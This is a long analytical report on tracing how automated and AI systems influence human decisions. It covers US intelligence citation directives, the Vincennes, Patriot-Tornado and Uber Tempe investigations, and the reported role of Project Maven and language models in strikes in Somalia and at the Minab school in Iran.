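The standard also covers data from providers that are not the original source. Pangea Research explains that the citation should then identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. If two commercial platforms sell ship positions from the same transponder network, an analyst could use these details to recognize that both platforms rely on one source.

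According to Pangea Research, a full intelligence assessment needs descriptors of source quality, a curated collection such as a daily media summary needs only to identify its sources, and an internal research database needs no formal citations. An AI output could therefore enter an internal database with little documentation and end up in an assessment after everyone has forgotten which tool produced it.

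Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, perhaps with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". The directive doesn't define substantial influence, so an agency has to decide for itself whether an AI summary that drew an analyst's attention to one report out of fifty requires a notice. A watermark on a whole document also wouldn't show which of its judgments the AI had affected.

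The directive holds staff responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. This settles their role responsibility but not their causal responsibility. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

These rules seem to have changed little since. In mid-2026, the Federation of American Scientists' online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the January 2015 version of Directive 206 and the December 2024 version of the AI citation standard. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still paired the two. Technical amendments to Directive 203 have added annual training for analysts and changed the role of the official who hears complaints about bias. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards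 should also cover the data given to an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. Its author says Directive 505 starts to close this gap, but warns that analysts' adherence to standards could become "performative".

### Whether analysts know what influenced them

An endnote records what the analyst believes the judgment depended on. Directive 206 doesn't require any check of that belief, such as giving a colleague the same file with one source removed. A reviewer of the finished report can confirm that a cited document exists and supports the text, but it is much harder to confirm that the document changed the analyst's mind.

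Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, reviewed research on how well experts know what shaped their judgments in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Experts in several fields tended to overestimate the importance of minor factors and didn't realise how much they relied on a few major ones. If intelligence analysts do the same, a report with 30 endnotes may depend mostly on three of them, and its author may honestly describe the evidence as broad.

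Heuer also describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted race results using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about the horses. More information made them more confident but no more accurate. Directive 206 requires a citation when a level of confidence depends on a source, which is sensible if sources can affect confidence without affecting the conclusion. But the experiment suggests that people may not notice when a source has affected only their confidence.

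Withdrawing a source doesn't necessarily undo its influence. In an experiment that Heuer recounts, students tried to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones and received false scores. Even after the researchers told them the scores were made up, students who had received high scores rated their own ability more highly than those who had received low ones. An analyst who learns that an informant lied or that a classifier was faulty may likewise keep the impression that source created and support it with other citations, so that the final report doesn't mention the withdrawn source.

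These experiments did not test analysts writing under Directive 206, and most participants were not intelligence analysts. The experiments' results do agree with what Rahman and colleagues found about people's reports of a chatbot's influence.

Each agency must evaluate its own products against the analytic standards in Directive 203. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters use a scoring guide based on the directive to assess 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Despite training, one rater's score was a poor guide to another's. Averages across several raters were much more consistent, and the team recommended using at least three. One reviewer's approval of a report's sourcing is therefore weak evidence that the sourcing is good, and even three reviewers who agree could all be unaware of what had influenced the author.

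Compliance probably varies by rule. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls, without having measured it, that only a tiny percentage used Directive 203's probability framework, although analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely". *Senate Report 119-51* describes a bill that would make each agency survey its staff every year on analytic objectivity. Such surveys might reveal pressure or bias that staff noticed, but not influence that they missed.

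Software can influence analysts in ways their citations don't show. In the 2026 essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, US naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital systems change how analysts form judgments, and that this is less visible than the gain in speed. Platforms that reward fast, readable work can make deeper understanding harder to sustain. An analyst can cite a summary the software displayed, but hardly the reports it ranked too low to be read.

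### Products outside the rules

Directive 206 applies only to types of product on a central list. Each agency nominates its own types, which must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The products must also be *disseminated*, which the directive defines as created by an agency's analysts, reviewed by the agency, and sent to readers outside it. This excludes drafts and internal assessments. It probably also excludes raw radar tracks and classifier flags that go straight from the software to an officer's screen, as well as much of what targeting systems produce.

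Agencies can request exemptions for types of product if mission-critical circumstances would consistently prevent compliance. They must remove the sourcing before releasing a product to the public. An outside investigator may therefore receive a report without endnotes and need special access to the original.

Directive 203 doesn't apply to purely law-enforcement information. If the coastguard's file on the ship contained only police reports, an analyst could summarise them without following its standards. If the file also contained an intercepted call from an intelligence agency, the standards would apply only to the call. Neither directive requires the officer who receives the analyst's report to record which parts led to the boarding.

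## Investigations that compared machine records with human accounts

In some past incidents, official investigators could compare a machine's recorded output with what people remembered and did. In three of the best-documented cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet in 2003, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. These systems are much older than today's AI models, but the investigators faced the same problem as someone investigating the coastguard's boarding.

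### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed their positions, speeds, altitudes and transponder codes, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft. Navy leaders feared that the disaster would discredit Aegis, according to Time. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, but the official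 investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Fogarty could establish this because Aegis had recorded its data on tape. The tapes also held every button that the operators pressed and which aircraft each had selected, so analysts could reconstruct what was on each console. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with the crew's testimony:

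| What a crew member recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|
| 7,700 feet when the plane was 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet |
| 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, around the time of firing | 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots |
| A transponder code that Iranian F-14s had used | Only a code of a kind that any aircraft can send |

The captain, Will Rogers, heard correct altitudes over the ship's internal circuit until the plane was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending, but it did not descend before the missiles hit it.

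Fogarty could partly explain the false memories. The plane did pass through 7,800 feet, but that was 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. At least one crew member had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it at the wrong time.

The F-14 code probably came from a real signal too. An operator had selected the plane near the runway and left his identification device pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. The device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The code appeared only once, and Fogarty couldn't confirm its source.

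Because of the tapes, investigators attributed the error to how the crew had read Aegis's measurements, rather than to the measurements themselves. But the tapes couldn't show why the petty officer reported a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. That uncertainty suggests investigators had no recording of his exact words.

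The record of button presses is more direct evidence of confusion. One operator tried more than 20 times to make Aegis assign a targeting radar to the plane, but the system rejected the commands because a colleague hadn't completed the authorisation.

### Whether the false reports mattered

Fogarty's main counterfactual was that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. This was an opinion, not a test result, and his superiors disagreed with each other about it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the plane was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and not answering warnings. He added that without the F-14 label, the plane would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact.

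The timeline offers some support for both views. When the plane was 28 miles away and the altitude reports were still correct, Rogers announced that he would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. But he held fire at 20 miles, and the false reports came between then and his decision to fire, which fits Crist's view. Over the same period, the plane came close enough to attack, and Rogers was running out of time to use his own missiles effectively.

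The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same plane at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. This is only a rough comparison, because his ship was not in the plane's path and he wasn't managing a gun battle.

Three other crew members supported the petty officer's report of a descent. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, Rogers's air-defence adviser counted the same evidence more than once when he treated the reports as confirming each other. The console in front of him showed the correct altitude, but he told investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

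### Criticism of the Vincennes inquiry

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and said it had functioned as designed. That seems fair for the sensors but too generous for the displays. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude, so someone else had to read it to him from a small display. Fogarty himself recommended reassessing the screens, and Crowe wanted them to separate crucial information from the rest. Whether Aegis contributed to the error therefore depends on what it is compared with. It did well compared with a system that measured altitude wrongly, but a system that showed altitude on the main screen might have prevented the mistake.

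The emphasis on stress also drew criticism. A 1992 thesis hosted on The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, offers organisational and contextual factors as another explanation. Fogarty's own report provides some support for this. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in a role that would normally have provided a second check.

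The inquiry wasn't independent either. A US admiral investigated a US ship, without access to the plane's flight recorder or wreckage. Crowe, who had given the public the inaccurate first account, then reviewed the result. Fogarty found no negligence, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of the one administrative censure that Crist had reported, according to another copy of the Department of Defense report. These are reasons for caution about the conclusion that Rogers acted prudently, but they cast little doubt on the recorded altitudes, which data from the Sides corroborated.

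### The Patriot battery and the Tornado, 2003

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members.

 

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry into the accident, which happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003.

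The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

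The battery lacked several sources that could have corrected the mistake. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies automatically to coded signals, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado didn't reply to the battery's encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, most likely because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

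The crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The missing reply was also one of the system's criteria for classifying missiles, so an operator who treated it as a separate reason to fire would have counted it twice.

The board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. Its summary makes several counterfactual claims, with different degrees of confidence:

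| Change | Effect, according to the board |
|---|---|
| The Tornado replies to the Mode 4 signal | Would have prevented the classification and the engagement |
| The crew waits longer | The system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| The crew sees the wider air picture | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Planners take the Patriot batteries into account | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

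The Mode 4 claim follows from how the system classified missiles. The other claims are judgments, and the summary doesn't mention any test of them. Engineers could have tested the claim about waiting by feeding the Tornado's expected path into the Patriot software, but not the claim about what the crew would have recognised.

The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". A factor did not have to pass the but-for test to be listed. For example, the board included the missing Mode 1 codes because their absence made an accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado couldn't have answered a Mode 1 signal either, and loading the codes would not have saved it.

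### How the American reviews divided the causes

A US Army statement on the Patriot's record lists two fatal friendly-fire incidents, involving the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and a third in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements. If that figure counts only the two fatal incidents, there were about 11 engagements in all.

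The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

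The British inquiry and the American panel both criticised "autonomous" operation, but the British inquiry meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, while the American panel meant that the software did too much without its operators. An Army briefing put more emphasis on the operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the briefing as saying that some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had faded because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

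None of these accounts includes a numerical share for the machine. The machine's classification almost certainly passes the but-for test, because the crew fired under rules for defending themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Douer and Meyer's model would also predict a very small human share for operators with so little information of their own. But the wrong classification alone was not enough, since a crew that waited might have seen the system correct the error.

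### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had far more data than the earlier investigators, including the software's classifications, video of the operator, and records from the operator's phone and the car's tablet.

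The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
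| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also didn't treat crossing as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

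The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The software didn't warn the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

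The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet and, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, that she had not been using either of her phones. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes before the crash. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the video showed her looking down from about 6 seconds before the crash until 1 second before it. The phone was outside the camera's view, so investigators needed the streaming records to identify what she was probably watching.

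### Tests of what could have prevented the crash

The NTSB report describes several tests of counterfactuals. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The variations weren't necessarily equally likely, so the chance of avoiding her wasn't necessarily 85%. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by driving the same model towards a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

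Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows better software could have prevented the crash, but Uber's engineers had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong.

The investigators also examined whether an attentive operator could have stopped. Police drove the car slowly towards an officer who stood with a bicycle on the woman's likely path, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an operator who started to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last curve would have stopped in time. This seems conservative. The car was then 243 feet away and travelling at about 65 feet per second, and full braking would have stopped it in about 70 feet. The operator therefore had roughly

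(243 − 70) / 65 = 2.7 seconds

These tests show that an attentive person could have seen the woman and stopped, but the police driver knew that someone would be standing there, so they don't show whether a typical operator would have. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time is consistent with that uncertainty.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. It did not list the software's misclassifications separately. It reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so the company has to provide other safeguards.

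The NTSB's approach is a sensible way to choose safety improvements, but it doesn't measure the software's influence. If the simulations are right, better classification, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would each have prevented the crash, so the absence of any one of them passes the but-for test. The NTSB's choice of probable cause reflects what it expected of the software, the braking and the operator, much as Halpern's refined definition depends on what counts as normal.

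Uber had several warnings that its operators might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed someone who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone use. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

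Nobody tested whether a second person would have prevented the crash. The NTSB's explanation for the operator's distraction is also an inference. The agency attributed it to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. Plenty of research supports this, and she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. But the video would also fit someone who had used her phone at work from the beginning. Footage of her earlier shifts could have helped distinguish these explanations by showing whether she looked away more as she gained experience.

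### What the recordings left open

| Inquiry | Established by records | Left to inference about people |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The altitude and transponder code that Aegis held, and the buttons pressed | Why a petty officer reported a descent, and whether Rogers would have held fire without that report |
| Patriot | The Tornado's flight path and the missing IFF reply | Whether the crew would have waited if they had seen the wider air picture |
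| Tempe | The classifications, the operator's gaze and the streaming | Why she stopped watching the road, and whether a second person would have helped |

In the Vincennes and Tempe inquiries, the recordings corrected accounts that investigators might otherwise have believed. Several of the Vincennes crew reported the same wrong altitude. Without the tapes, investigators might well have concluded that Aegis had displayed a descending aircraft, and blamed the machine.

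The cases also differ in how the causes combined. Fogarty listed 16 reasons for Rogers to fire in the Vincennes case, so Rogers might have fired even without the false altitude. In Kuwait and Tempe, several safeguards failed together, and more than one of them could have prevented the deaths on its own. An investigator who removes one input at a time may therefore find no but-for cause in a case like the Vincennes and several in a case like Tempe. Neither result means that the machine's share was especially small or large.

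The only counterfactuals anyone tested thoroughly were about equipment. Engineers could rerun software and measure brakes, but they couldn't test what Rogers, the Patriot crew or the Uber operator would have done in different circumstances.

### A flight recorder for autonomous systems

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the system sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could work out why it acted as it did. Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard for the box in 2022, but the draft covers only social robots, which interact with people.

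The Uber car already recorded most of what such a box would hold. The crash shows one reason to have more than one recorder. Volvo's modules separately recorded the car's movements, and the NTSB found that the two records matched. Only Uber's system recorded the classifications, so investigators had no second record to check them against. For the Vincennes, the Navy delivered the tapes by hand under a documented chain of custody. Like the signature on a photograph, this protects only against later changes.

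A recorder that covers only the machine would also miss much of the evidence investigators most needed. On the Vincennes, the false altitude reached the captain by voice. In Tempe, the most revealing evidence about the operator came from a camera pointed at her and from a television streaming company. A black box on the coastguard's drone could preserve the classifier's flag, but if a colleague misread the flag aloud, only a recording of the bridge would show what the officer heard.

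## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and Iran

Outsiders who study how AI has affected recent US air strikes rely on casualty counts, satellite images and what officials, most of them anonymous, tell journalists. They have no recordings like the Navy's tapes from Aegis or the NTSB's full log of the Uber car's classifications.

### What Maven combines and where people decide

The strikes discussed here involve Project Maven, a Pentagon programme with two main parts. Shabibi describes one as a set of computer-vision models that detect people and vehicles in drone and satellite imagery. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its role in targeting, and the software company Palantir took over.

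The Smart System can also suggest targets, rank them and help choose weapons, as Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Senior US officials said they used the system to identify the most important targets in the 2026 Iran campaign, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

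Public accounts differ on what Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both accounts could describe the same work if officers turned most of the points of interest into targets.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that people make decisions about a fixed target, such as a naval base, at several stages. Analysts add it to a list that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the target again, and if something seems odd they can have software compare old and new satellite images. Under this procedure, Maven would mainly influence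 which targets reach the reviewers, in what order and how fast. But the sources were describing normal practice, which staff may not have followed on a busy day.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

The military introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the programme in 2026. Shabibi's study, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, to which the last row adds a calculation:

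| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for 19. If we apply the higher rate before adding the extra strikes, the strikes account for 46 and the rate for 8.

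The increase in strikes may be partly due to Maven, which was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If so, an analyst who compared only the harm per strike would miss much of Maven's influence.

Other things changed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Shabibi also notes that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more harm per strike or both, with or without Maven.

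The US loosened its strike rules about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. A better comparison would set those nine months against the two years that followed, since the looser rules applied throughout, though the nine months might include too few strikes to show much. Researchers could also look for a country where the US loosened its rules at the same time but didn't use Maven, and check whether harm rose there too.

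The higher rate of harm could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 17, so the figures are compatible with both no change and a large increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians.

No one outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. If only a few did, the comparison mostly measures something other than Maven's effect. Shabibi concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

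Official inquiries haven't shown how much AI influenced particular strikes. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. When Airwars asked about an earlier strike in Iraq, Central Command first replied that there was no indication of AI use, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that had used AI. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, but they could have done so whether Maven had a large influence on the strike or none.

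The study does support Shabibi's more cautious conclusion that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the published remarks don't address the Somali figures. A similar study of current strikes would be harder. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December.

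One strike in Syria shows more about Maven's influence than all the Somali totals. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) takes this account of Maven's part from Manson's book. If that account is right, the detection probably passes the but-for test, though someone might have noticed the vehicle a minute later. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

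### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals. The local prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April, including a six-month-old fetus, and withdrew an earlier figure of 168. Some later reports still used 168, or higher figures from Iranian officials and state media.

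The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images also show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

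The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). That is compatible with American officials' statements to journalists that planners chose the building because they thought it was still part of the base.

### Reported causes

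The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November, according to O'Connor's article in Newsweek, so the public knows of its findings only through leaks. The New York Times spoke in March to people briefed on the preliminary findings. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, used three anonymous sources. Bloomberg's September investigation relied on officials involved in the review, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises much of Bloomberg's reporting. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, lists the contributing factors that Bloomberg reported.

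| Reported contributor | What reportedly happened | Reported by | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military, and Central Command made coordinates from it | The New York Times | People briefed on preliminary findings |
| Old imagery | Satellite images used in targeting were out of date | Bloomberg, via Erfan | Officials involved in the review |
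| Ignored warnings | Senior commanders bypassed database alerts that intelligence on targets was out of date | Cohen | Three people whose roles CNN didn't give |
| Staff cuts | Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes | Officials involved in the review, with Bloomberg linking the missing check to the cuts |
| Maven's recommendation | Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes | Officials involved in the review |
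| Reliance on Maven | Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes | Officials involved in the review |

The old label is the best-supported cause. Several outlets reported it from different groups of sources, and it fits the satellite images. Both findings about Maven come from Bloomberg's sources. Officials who worked on the review would have seen evidence that the public has not, but "too much confidence" is still their judgment about other people's thinking. We don't know whether they had display logs to support it or only interviews.

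Missing information and ignored warnings were separate problems. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst wrote a note in 2019, but it never reached the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected. The alerts in Cohen's report did reach commanders, but two of the sources said the commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Commanders could have learned from an alert that the intelligence was old, but they would have needed the note to learn that the site had changed.

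Earlier reports had played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintain target lists. Those sources spoke before the inquiry had finished, and some were describing how targeting usually works. Their accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because people could have left the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have recommended the building based on that label. The headlines "Humans — not AI — are to blame" and "Pentagon Blames AI" each point to one cause, but human error and AI may both have contributed.

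If Maven took the label from the database, its recommendation was no evidence that the building was military. A planner who saw the site in the database and then on Maven's list might have taken them for two sources in agreement, as the coastguard officer did with the flag and the summary. Public reports don't establish whether any planner reasoned this way, or whether Maven also used more recent images.

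Figures for Maven's accuracy don't help much here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those tests concerned recognising objects in images, whereas the reported mistake at Minab was in a database entry that people had written years earlier.

### What the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic have said

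The Pentagon has mostly said that its investigation is continuing. According to Airwars, as of June the US had not formally admitted harming civilians at Minab, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report".

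Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could mean that Maven worked as designed, but it could have done so and still recommended a school. As with Aegis on the Vincennes, whether the software contributed is a separate question from whether it malfunctioned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that a human makes the final decision and admitted that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Amnesty International USA criticised this as shifting the blame to the military. Amodei's admission suggests that Anthropic either had no record of how the military used Claude for these targets or had not examined one, but it is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved.

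The retired general David Petraeus likewise said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. Bloomberg also reports that people made the decision, so there is little dispute about that, but its account does not establish how much Maven influenced them.

### Whether the school would have been hit without Maven

To apply the but-for test, we need to know what would have happened if Maven had made no recommendation and planners had worked from the old target data alone. The answer depends mainly on what they had already decided:

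| Status of the building before Maven's recommendation | Probable result without the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Already scheduled for attack on the first day | The same strike |
| On the long-term list, but with no date | A later strike, or none |
| Not on any target list | No strike |

Albergotti's sources thought the naval compound was probably already on Central Command's list, which makes the third row less likely, although the compound's entry might not have covered the school building. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing Iranian targets for years but added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, and that it was unclear whether the school was among them. Even if the building had been listed for decades, Maven could have moved it into the first day's attacks.

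A mistake from 1999 offers some support for the view that the strike could have happened without AI. The CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. This shows that old data and a missed check can be enough to cause such a strike, but not how likely planners without Maven would have been to make the same mistake at Minab.

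Timing mattered more at Minab than in most strikes. The school had announced that it was closing because the war had begun, but children were still waiting for their families when the missiles hit. Many of the parents said this was within about half an hour of the first notice. A strike on the same building that afternoon would probably have killed far fewer people. So even if the building would eventually have been hit without Maven, the deaths might not have occurred.

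Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which could have brought the strike forward. But the planners prepared the first day's attacks before the war started, and without Maven they might have started preparing earlier. They might also have chosen fewer targets, and whether this one stayed on the list would then depend on how important they considered it.

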